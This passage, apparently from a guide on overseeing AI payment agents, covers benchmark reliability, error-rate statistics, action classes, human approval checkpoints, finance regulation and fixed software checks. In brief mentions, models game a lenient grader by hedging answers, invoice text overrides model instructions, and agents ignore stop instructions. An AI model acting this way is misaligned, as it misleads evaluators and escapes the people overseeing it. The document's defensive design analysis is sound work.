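Newer models score higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon as meeting 71.5% of criteria, Gemini 4 Carbon 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 70.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with July's, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a smaller set of 100 tasks, scored over four runs instead of three. It reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

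Consistency looks better in a related test of banking, consulting and legal work. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, report that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts. They first had to fix the grader, which only checked whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the text. Models had been raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with a single right one. A lenient grader might accept "$4,000, or $5,000 if the deposit is excluded", but a bank would need one amount. When the new grader gave such answers zero, the single-attempt scores of some older models fell by more than 20%.

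People do worse than one might expect on work like this. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) gave four simplified versions of the accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Unlike in a real job, the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company. Still, an agent can do much better than people and make far more errors than the error budget allows.

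### When the parts are right and the total is wrong

The FinBalance test measures a model's ability to write journal entries separately from its ability to calculate a balance sheet from them. Each model reads a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts, writes the journal entries, and reports the resulting balance sheet. Tumpati and colleagues then run the model's entries through ordinary ledger software and compare the results. Of six models, none among the newest, the best got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. DeepSeek Chat got 6.7% right, but software would have produced a correct balance sheet from its entries 47.3% of the time.

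Letting a program do the arithmetic is an easy fix for a good part of that failure, but the citation errors have no easy fix. In one set of runs, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and stronger instructions about citation hardly helped. An auditor who followed those references would find documents that don't support the entry.

Tumpati and colleagues also tried telling the models where their reported balance sheet differed from their own entries. Exact scores rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictory documents. A company that looked only at the balance-sheet score would have counted the change as an improvement, which is a good reason to report failures by type.

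### What agreement between runs leaves out

Repeated runs are easy to compare because no answer key is needed. But runs can reach the same decision through different steps, as in the earlier test of Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models show the same pattern. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 synthetic finance cases. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave a case's most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common path, meaning the same tools in the same order with the same inputs and results.

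Some of those differences are harmless, such as a differently worded reason for sending a case to a person. Others may not be. In one data-quality case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for similar past problems using slightly different terms across three runs. Two runs found a record covering 50 earlier cases, and the third found nothing. All three reached the same decision, but the third did so with less information.

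Agreement scores can't reveal gaps in the logs. Khatchadourian deleted every tool call from the logs of 48 runs by two small models, and the scores stayed perfect because the logs were all equally empty. Only a comparison with a separate record of completed calls exposed the deletion.

Some errors also recurred across runs. In all three runs, one small model chose to investigate a $20 discrepancy instead of escalating it, although the test's rules required escalation above $10. Khatchadourian found the same pattern on a larger scale when comparing two models as gatekeepers for bank actions, using cases with known correct verdicts. One model gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the rules. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but more accurate, at 82.6%.

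### How many clean cases a near-zero claim needs

Suppose the agent gets through *n* test invoices without a single error. If its true error rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if an agent makes no errors in *n* cases, its error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Claude Opus 5's 20 perfect runs are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 15%, and the true rate could be higher because the runs covered only four tasks. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, the payment company needs about 30,000 cases without an error, or three months of invoices.

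A single error in the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000.

The test is also harder to pass than the target suggests. An agent with a true error rate of one in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error. To have an even chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 43,000. If the company adjusts the instructions after each failed test and tries again, an agent that never improves beyond one in 10,000 still has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Each new attempt needs fresh invoices, and the company should report how many attempts it made.

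Running 3,000 invoices ten times each doesn't produce 30,000 independent cases. The agent may misread the same smudged digit on all ten runs, and if the set contains no smudges, repeating the runs won't show that the agent misreads them. A set of 30,000 invoices from only a handful of suppliers has the same limitations.

Reporting errors by type leaves even fewer cases from which to estimate each rate. Suppose the company tests 3,000 invoices and finds 30 wrong payments, of which 18 are wrong amounts and 12 are duplicates. None went to the wrong payee, but zero in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000, or ten misdirected payments a month.

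Pan and colleagues hold that any change to the model, instructions, tools or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects, since earlier results may no longer apply. Replaying three months of archived invoices can take much less than three months, which helps if the provider replaces the model every few months. The archive can't include next quarter's new suppliers or a kind of fraud that nobody has tried yet, so the company has to keep measuring after launch.

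### Why testing runs out

A large test can verify a limit of one wrong payment in 10,000, but verifying the much lower limit needed for a loss that would close the company is impractical. If the directors will accept such a loss no more than once a century, and the agent makes 120,000 payments a year, the rate must be below one in 12 million. By the rule of three, verifying that rate would take 36 million payments without such a loss, or 300 years of payments.

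Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software in aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand machines running day and night. They also rejected the shortcut of combining several less reliable programs and multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

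*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, shows that if we know almost nothing about a system except that it has run for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). After a year without a failure, the system therefore has only about a 50% chance of running for another year without one, and a 90% chance of running for about six more weeks.

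The usual reply is that testing doesn't have to be the only evidence. Engineers also know how a system works, and some designs rule out a failure whatever the unreliable part does. Suppose the company's bank refuses any transfer above $50,000 unless two people have signed it. A misreading by the agent then can't send $5 million to a stranger in a single payment. An engineer can establish this by reading the rule and trying amounts on either side of the limit, without any statistics about the model. The rule leaves other routes open, such as a hundred payments of $50,000, and each needs its own barrier. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good design and formal proof add confidence, but saw no sound way to turn them into a figure anywhere near one in a billion.

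The reply is much stronger when the target is one error in 10,000, because a company can test enough cases to show that the agent and a check together meet it. With 30 errors in 3,000 invoices, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 1.4%. To bring that down to one in 10,000, a check must miss no more than one wrong payment in 140. By the rule of three, the company can show this if the check stops all of about 400 wrong payments in a test. The two tests need around 3,400 cases instead of 30,000, but confidence in the combined result is slightly lower.

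Getting 400 wrong payments is difficult. At an error rate of 1%, the agent would have to process 40,000 invoices to make that many, which is more work than the test this method was meant to replace. The company can instead create them by altering account numbers and amounts in correct payments. But then it measures how well the check catches errors that its staff thought of, rather than those the agent actually makes. If the agent misreads a blurred scan, the check may misread it too.

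## Deciding which actions need a person

The invented company's agent takes about 20 steps to pay a supplier. The company can't have a person approve every step, and it doesn't need to, because mistakes in most of them do no harm until the money leaves. To find the few steps that need approval, the company has to list everything the agent can do and sort the list by the damage a mistake would cause.

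### Listing what the agent can do

The list of actions should come from the agent's tools and logins, not from its job description. An agent bought to pay invoices may also be able to edit supplier records because an administrator copied a clerk's permissions. Hsu and colleagues, whose MLCommons draft proposes a standard way to describe financial agents, have assessors look for this. If a bank's policy gives an agent read-only access but its login allows it to write, the assessor records a conflict, and a later test establishes what the agent can actually do.

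For some agents, it is hard to list everything they can do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. A team of agents may also be able to do things that no member can do alone. If one agent looks up the invoice, another builds the payment and a third submits it, the company has to assess the three together. Hsu and colleagues recommend close scrutiny of any agent whose owner can't list its tools on request.

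The company also needs a list of actions the agent must never take. Hsu and colleagues write an agent's scope as

*S* = (*T*, *O*, *A*⁺, *A*⁻, *C*)

where *T* is how independently the agent works, *O* is the setting it works in, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* is the set of controls around it. A claim that the agent is reliable holds only inside that scope. Good results on supplier payments are no evidence about payroll.

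### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly in order of how hard they are to undo and how much they can lead to.

| Class | Example | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Look up a transaction | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Calculate a score | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write a memo | Yes |
| A4 Recommend | Suggest how to settle a case | Yes |
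| A5 Write to internal records | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within limits | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it increases other risks |
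| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | Increases other risks |

The software's sophistication doesn't affect its place on this scale. On this scale alone, Hsu and colleagues rank an agent that reads records with no supervision as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. In a framework for its bank examiners, the OCC (2026) similarly says that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

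The classes ignore data leaks, so reading a patient's file counts as harmless. Hsu and colleagues therefore record the sensitivity of the data separately, along with the number and kinds of people an agent's actions affect. The IMDA's list of risk factors likewise includes access to sensitive data, as well as reversibility and how much error the work can tolerate.

Neither list includes how soon somebody would notice a mistake, but an action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices in time. If a payment goes to a stranger's account and nobody notices until the supplier complains six weeks later, the money may be gone.

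Here is how the invented company might sort its agent's actions before launch, taking all of this into account.

| Action | Class | Can it be undone? | Likely loss | When somebody would notice | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and purchase order | A1 | Nothing to undo | None until a payment relies on it | At release, if the reviewer opens the invoice | None at this step |
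| Choose the ledger account | A5 | Yes, in a minute | About $50, to the company | Month-end | Checks a sample afterwards |
| Prepare the payment | A3 | Yes | None until release | At release | None at this step |
| Hold a suspicious payment | A8 | Yes, but the supplier waits | A late fee | When the supplier chases it | Receives a notice |
| Email a supplier | A7 | No | Usually small, unless it reveals confidential details | The same day, or never | Approves before sending |
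| Release a payment | A9 | Only if the bank or recipient cooperates | $5,000 on average, to the company or supplier | Days for a duplicate, weeks for a wrong payee | Approves before release |
| Change a supplier's bank details | A5 | The record, yes, but not payments already sent | Every payment to that supplier until somebody notices | Weeks | Makes the change; the agent may not |
| Raise its own payment limit, or create another agent | A11, A12 | Not reliably | No fixed ceiling | Perhaps never | Makes the change; the agent may not |

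An action's class isn't enough to decide whether it needs a person. Changing a supplier's bank details is in the same class as adding a note, since both edit an internal record, but one wrong change misdirects every later payment to that supplier. A reviewer who checks those payments against the supplier record will approve them all because the details match.

A digit misread in the first row of the table causes no loss until the sixth. The company can therefore leave the reading step unreviewed, as long as whoever approves the release sees the account number on the original invoice next to the one on the payment.

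### Five tiers of autonomy

Hsu and colleagues also grade an agent's independence on five tiers, adapted from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The payment examples in this table are invented.

| Tier | What the agent does | The payment agent at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the work | Summarises invoices for a clerk, who pays them |
| T1 | Performs one action each time a person asks | Fills in one payment form for a clerk to check and send |
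| T2 | Works through several steps, but a person approves every material action | Prepares each payment and waits for a reviewer |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a set warning sign | Releases routine payments and passes odd ones to a clerk |
| T4 | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time, while software blocks anything outside them | Releases any payment within the limits and notifies a clerk afterwards |

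A sixth label, U for "unprofiled", covers agents whose limits, permitted actions or fallback nobody has specified. Hsu and colleagues treat this label as a finding that the institution must fix, or else it must suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

The tiers also differ in who takes over when the agent can't continue. Up to T2, a person is already involved in the work. At T3, the agent hands the case to someone who may not have been following it, and Hsu and colleagues see that handoff as the main risk. At T4, no person is available to take over, so the software has to reach a safe state on its own. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent whose human backup is unreliable.

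That argument is stronger for some work than for others. A payment agent can safely stop and leave an invoice unpaid, which at worst costs a late fee. But a trading agent that stops after buying only one of two offsetting positions may leave its firm exposed to movements in the whole market.

#### When the approvals are a formality

An agent counts as T2 only if its approval logs show that reviewers spend time on their decisions and sometimes edit or reject its proposals, regardless of the software's settings. If the logs show people approving by reflex, Hsu and colleagues class the agent as T3, because that is how it operates in practice. The institution can test for reflexive approval by occasionally inserting a proposal with a deliberate error, which the software blocks if a reviewer approves it.

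This rule is good, but T3 is arguably too generous a label. A T3 agent asks for help when it is unsure. An agent may have no way to ask if its designers expected a person to approve every payment. If its reviewers then approve every request without checking it, nobody is deciding which payments deserve attention, and the agent fits the description of U better than that of T3.

Hsu and colleagues also have not settled how to apply the rule. They acknowledge that the link between approval logs and tiers needs field testing, and they list two related research questions: which log patterns indicate careful review, and how consistently different assessors would grade the same agent. On the first question, a reviewer who approves 99% of payments may be careless or may be reviewing an agent that is right 99% of the time.

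The draft also gives each agent a single tier, while the company's table treats each action separately. The payment agent would be at T2 when it releases money, but it holds suspicious payments without asking anybody, which looks more like T4. Requiring approval for holds just to give the agent a single tier would be a mistake, because holding a payment is the safest thing the agent can do when it is unsure.

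Hsu and colleagues are stricter in their own payments example, a bank's agent that sorts out payments that have gone wrong. It works at T2 and may read, analyse, draft and update internal records, but it may not move funds or contact customers. When it tries to move money, software blocks and logs the attempt. The invented company gives its agent more power, so the company's reviewers matter more.

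### How much should people approve?

The IMDA recommends human approval at "significant checkpoints". These include high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. They also include unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also want to set their own checkpoints, for instance by asking to approve purchases above a certain amount.

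Taken literally, that would require a person to approve all 10,000 of the company's monthly payments. But the same document describes arrangements in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and warns that continuous oversight of everything an agent does becomes impractical at scale. It leaves the organisation to decide which actions need approval.

In one case study, Dayos, which sells business automation software, replaced its own IT help desk with an agent. To decide which requests needed a person, it scored each type before launch on the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a sample is audited biweekly. For another 30%, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem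 and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The scoring is sensible, but the percentages make the boundaries between the tiers look clearer than they are. "Access requests" are in the automatic tier and "permission modifications" are in the forbidden one, although granting access usually means modifying a permission. In the automatic tier, the person who asked for help also confirms the agent's solution, so somebody impersonating an employee to get a password reset would confirm it. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on licences, but the case study gives no error rate for any tier.

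#### The case against approving everything

Approving all 20 steps of every payment would mean 200,000 approvals a month, which would take about 556 hours even at ten seconds each. Spending three minutes on each finished payment would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time employees, and give the reviewers time to open the invoice. The company gets far more protection by concentrating its reviewers on the release.

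At an invented wage of $40 an hour, those 500 hours cost $20,000 a month, or $2 a payment, far less than the $500,000 the agent misdirects each month without checks. If the reviewers caught every error, they would pay for themselves even if the company normally recovered 95% of that money. Cost alone is therefore a weak argument against reviewing every release at this company, though it would be a strong one if the average payment were $20.

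Delay matters more, because the agent prepares 60 payments an hour and a careful reviewer gets through 20, so three reviewers can only just keep up. If one is off sick, the queue grows by about 160 payments a day. The obvious way to clear the queue is to spend less time on each payment.

The best argument against requiring a person to approve every action is that reviewers stop looking. If about 1 in 100 payments is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 an hour sees an error about every five hours. If fixed checks have already removed nine in ten errors, the reviewer sees one about every 50 hours, which is more than a working week. The IMDA warns that continuous approval can cause automation bias and alert fatigue.

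A company can also ask for fewer approvals by making each one cover more. Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, reads files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for the session, and approval to run a particular kind of command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the software requires approval again. A finance department could give similar standing approval for, say, a fixed monthly rent payment to a known account. The approval should name the amount and the account, because one that names only the payee would also cover a payment to a fraudster using the payee's name.

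#### The case against approving little

Many companies require approval only for payments above a certain amount. Suppose the invented company reviews only payments above $20,000, which make up 5% of the total. Those 500 payments account for at least a fifth of the money. But if errors are equally common at every size, 95 of the 100 wrong payments each month go out without review. The threshold limits the largest losses but barely helps meet an error budget based on the number of wrong payments. Fraudsters who know the threshold can also avoid review by keeping their invoices below it.

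When people approve few of an agent's actions, errors can also accumulate before anybody sees them. If, at 9 a.m., an agent starts paying every invoice twice, it can make about 240 duplicate payments by 1 p.m., worth $1.2 million at the average payment size. A person who checks the bank statement the next day won't see any of them until then.

For a new agent with a 1% error rate, the company should therefore have a person approve every release and almost nothing else. It can require fewer approvals once it has evidence that fixed checks catch the same errors as the reviewers.

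### Binding law

Most legal rules on human oversight depend on who could be harmed. A company paying its suppliers can largely choose its own checkpoints, but a lender deciding whether to give someone a loan cannot.

In the European Union, the lender's main obligation comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant reach a human, give their side and contest the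 result.

A lender can't avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and they don't count token involvement. The MLCommons rule on reflexive approvals is similar, but here a lender that misjudges the reviewer's real role can break the law.

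In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to credit scores. Producing an automated score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank that has a person review applications after they are scored, but in practice refuses everyone with a low score, may therefore have placed its reviewer too late.

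The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated means to assess their creditworthiness. They can demand an explanation and a review of the decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will also require providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals but not detecting financial fraud. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

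Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan. It requires that kind of approval only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Hsu and colleagues point out that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, so two banks could both claim to comply while giving their agents very different amounts of freedom.

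An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, lenders' credit scoring is governed mainly by the GDPR and consumer credit rules. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to make most significant decisions about people automatically, provided they tell the person and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The new law counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision that a reviewer merely clicks to approve still counts as solely automated.

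#### Trading, where the law puts software first

The US market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar market. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must automatically reject it if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to be a duplicate. The broker must keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control.

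No person has to approve an order, which makes sense for trades that take a fraction of a second. Instead, the broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The SEC enforced the rule against Knight Capital after faulty software cost the firm more than $460 million in 2012. The same controls apply whether a trader, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent created the order.

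The lending and trading rules protect against different harms. A credit refusal affects one person, who can point out a mistake such as confused identity, and a human can correct the decision a week later. A malfunctioning trading program does its damage before anyone could read its first order. Supplier payments fall in between. They are slow enough for a person to approve, but so frequent that the person needs software to catch most errors first.

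### Guidance and supervision

US banking agencies have written a good deal about AI in 2026 but have not created any new duty to put a person in the loop. In April, the Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The agencies left out agents because, they said, generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes ordinary rule-based software, so it covers neither a bank's payment agent nor the fixed checks around it.

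The exclusion is in a footnote. Under the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls such tools need. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. The footnote would be a weak defence for a bank that let an agent send wires without adequate controls.

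The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance in April, also announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have issued it.

The OCC published the examiner framework mentioned above in November. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, including ordinary systems as well as very advanced ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that "human in the loop" means a person approves an action beforehand, while "human on the loop" means a person watches and can stop it. The level of human involvement can depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible, and the volume of work.

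These are nearly the same factors that Hsu and colleagues and the IMDA use, which is some evidence that they are the right ones. But the OCC does not require banks to apply them. Its framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster concludes that it creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards.

A bank may have to explain its checkpoints to an examiner even though no rule specifies where they belong. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, outside vendors and kill switches during routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

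Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year placing agents outside their guidance, with some state attorneys general, who want Congress to do the opposite. The agencies' position has a practical basis, since detailed rules for agents could be out of date within months, but this applies more to rules about technology than to rules about actions. For example, requiring a person to approve changes to a supplier's bank details would still make sense with next year's models.

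#### Brokers, Britain and Singapore

FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires firms to supervise their business whatever technology they use. Its oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, adds no new requirements but discusses AI agents separately. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict their behaviour.

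Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, because existing ones cover consumer protection and the accountability of senior managers. In January 2026 it opened a review of how AI, including agents, could change retail finance. The same month, a parliamentary committee urged the regulator to publish guidance by the end of the year on how the existing rules apply to AI.

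Singapore's IMDA framework is also guidance, and it covers every industry. For finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. In July 2026, it published SAFR, a reference model for checking an agent's actions before they execute.

The British approach settles who is accountable for an agent, which the US guidance leaves open. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for every agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. Britain's binding senior managers' rules require banks to assign responsibility for major areas of the business to named executives. Those executives can face personal penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, including one that an agent causes.

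## Fixed checks and orchestration around the agent

At the invented company, a person approves every release, but ordinary software can stop most of the wrong payments before they reach that person. To make this possible, engineers split the job between three programs. The agent proposes a payment, a second program checks it against fixed rules, and a third, the only one with a bank login, makes the payment if the checks pass.

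The orchestrator, the ordinary software around the model, enforces this sequence. It decides which step runs next, which tools the agent can use and when the agent has to stop.

### Propose, check, execute

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes this pattern in detail. The agent proposes a payment by filling in a form with a separate field for each fact, such as the payee and the amount. The checking program compares the form with the company's current rules and, if everything fits, issues a signed token that authorises that exact payment. The token expires after a set time and works only once. The paying program verifies the token against the form, so the payment fails if the bank account changes after the check.

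In computer security, a gatekeeper like this is called a reference monitor. Every request has to pass through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough for an engineer to examine thoroughly. An instruction telling the model to follow the payment policy meets none of these conditions. The model may ignore the instruction, text in an invoice may override it, and nobody can confirm how a language model will behave by inspecting it.

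Gong and colleagues tested three designs on 36 scripted attacks, including swapped recipients, expired permissions and repeated requests. A design that gave the agent direct access to payments let all 36 through. A design that ran common checks first but issued no token let 20 through, and the full design stopped all 36. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests. The tests used no language model, and Gong and colleagues say they expected perfect scores wherever a check was compulsory or missing. The tests therefore confirm that the code works as designed, but they don't measure how many of a real agent's errors it would stop.

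### One payment through the checks

The pump motor costs $5,000 and the company has already paid a $1,000 deposit, so the correct payment is $4,000.

The agent can read the mailbox, look up orders and suppliers, and submit a payment form. It has no bank login and no tool for editing supplier records. If an invoice includes the line "our bank details have changed, please update your records", the agent can't make the change, even if it misjudges the request as genuine. Restricting tools and logins doesn't prevent mistakes in the agent's permitted work, such as submitting a form with the wrong amount.

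Each field on the form accepts only one type of value. The amount must be a whole number of cents, the currency must come from a short list, and the supplier number must exist. These typed fields stop a form that is missing its currency or invoice number, but they accept a wrong value in the right format. An international bank account number (IBAN) contains two check digits that expose any single misread digit, but US account numbers have no standard check digits, so if the agent misreads an 8 as a 3, the number still looks valid.

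The agent copies the price, quantity, tax and deposit onto the form, and a program does the arithmetic. This eliminates the model's own calculation errors and exposes invoices that don't add up. But if the agent never finds the deposit and enters zero, the program will subtract zero from $5,000, and the balance will be too high even though the arithmetic is correct.

Next, the program compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, a check accountants call a three-way match. This can reveal a wrong price, a missing delivery or an invoice for something nobody ordered, but it won't reveal the deposit, because the invoice and the order both show $5,000. Companies tend to tolerate small differences, and a 2% tolerance would let through an error of up to $100 on this motor.

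The program also compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier record. A mismatch may mean that the agent misread a digit, the supplier changed banks or somebody is attempting fraud. The program can't distinguish these cases, so it stops the payment. The check misses the fraud if a fraudster has already persuaded a clerk to change the supplier record, because the two accounts will match.

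Caps limit the damage from errors that get past the other checks. The bank requires two signatures for transfers above $50,000, and the company's own software stops the agent after 90 payments in an hour, when it usually makes 60. An agent that started paying every invoice twice would reach the hourly cap after 45 minutes, with 45 duplicate payments worth $225,000. Without the cap, it could make 240 duplicate payments in four hours. Neither cap stops a single $5,000 payment to the wrong account, and 100 errors scattered across a month won't trigger the hourly cap.

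To prevent double payment, the paying program gives every payment a unique key and rejects any key it has already used. In conventional software, a retry repeats the original request and so carries the same key. But a language model rewrites the request each time, and Wang and colleagues point out that a key derived from the original request may not match the new one. They also cite research in which agents restored from a saved state can repeat payments they have already made. The paying program should therefore build the key from facts that stay the same, such as the supplier and invoice numbers. This catches a second copy of the same invoice, but it doesn't catch an invoice that the supplier has reissued under a new number, or detect that the plant manager has already bought a motor with a company card.

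A payment that passes all these checks waits for a day. This gives the supplier time to send a correction, or the bank time to send a fraud warning. The program then has to run its checks again, because the facts may have changed. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, give examples of what can go wrong without a second check. An agent may quote a fee that has changed since the agent looked it up. A trading system may set money aside for an order and later treat that reservation as permission to trade, although nothing has checked the current price.

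Tang and colleagues' design rechecks each authorisation at the moment of use. It gave the intended answer in all 616 test cases, but they wrote the cases themselves and acknowledge that the result shows only that the software follows its specification. Part of the design has also handled real customer requests at a digital-asset platform. An internal review there was favourable, but the published account contains no figures.

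### Citigroup's 711 warnings

A hard check is a fixed rule in ordinary software that blocks an action and that neither the agent nor its operator can override. A warning leaves the decision to whoever reads it. In May 2022, an order at Citigroup's London trading business triggered both.

According to 2024 notices from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. This created an order worth $444 billion. Hard checks blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in pieces on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

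The trader saw a pop-up with 711 warning messages, most visible only by scrolling, and could dismiss it without reading them all. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order, and the FCA criticised the firm for not having one. Checking each field's data type would not have helped, because 58 million was a valid number in either field. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

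An agent may also notice evidence of an error and carry on, as some did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. If a mismatch is serious enough to warn the agent about, the software should block the payment until somebody resolves it.

### After the money has left

Each morning, a program compares the bank statement with the list of authorised payments. This reconciliation reveals any payment that the bank made twice or that nobody authorised. It can't reveal that the company paid $5,000 for the motor instead of $4,000, because both records show $5,000. To find that error, the company needs an outside document, such as a supplier statement showing a $1,000 credit.

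The company also needs a reversal procedure covering who calls the bank, how soon, and who contacts the recipient. It reduces losses from errors once somebody notices them, but it can't force a stranger to return the money. Resetting the agent won't bring the money back either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined, even though most of those runs involved answering questions.

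A stop switch should cut off the payment program's access to the bank, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop. The switch prevents only future payments, and somebody has to know when to use it.

Knight Capital, a US broker, needed such a switch on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A later change had also broken the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled an order. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders and didn't stop. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes.

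Knight had several controls that could have limited its loss of more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

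To avoid similar failures, the payment company has to connect its caps to the program that makes payments. When something goes wrong, its staff should stop payments before they look for the cause. They should also test the reversal procedure in advance, since an untested one can add to the damage.

### Singapore's checkpoint

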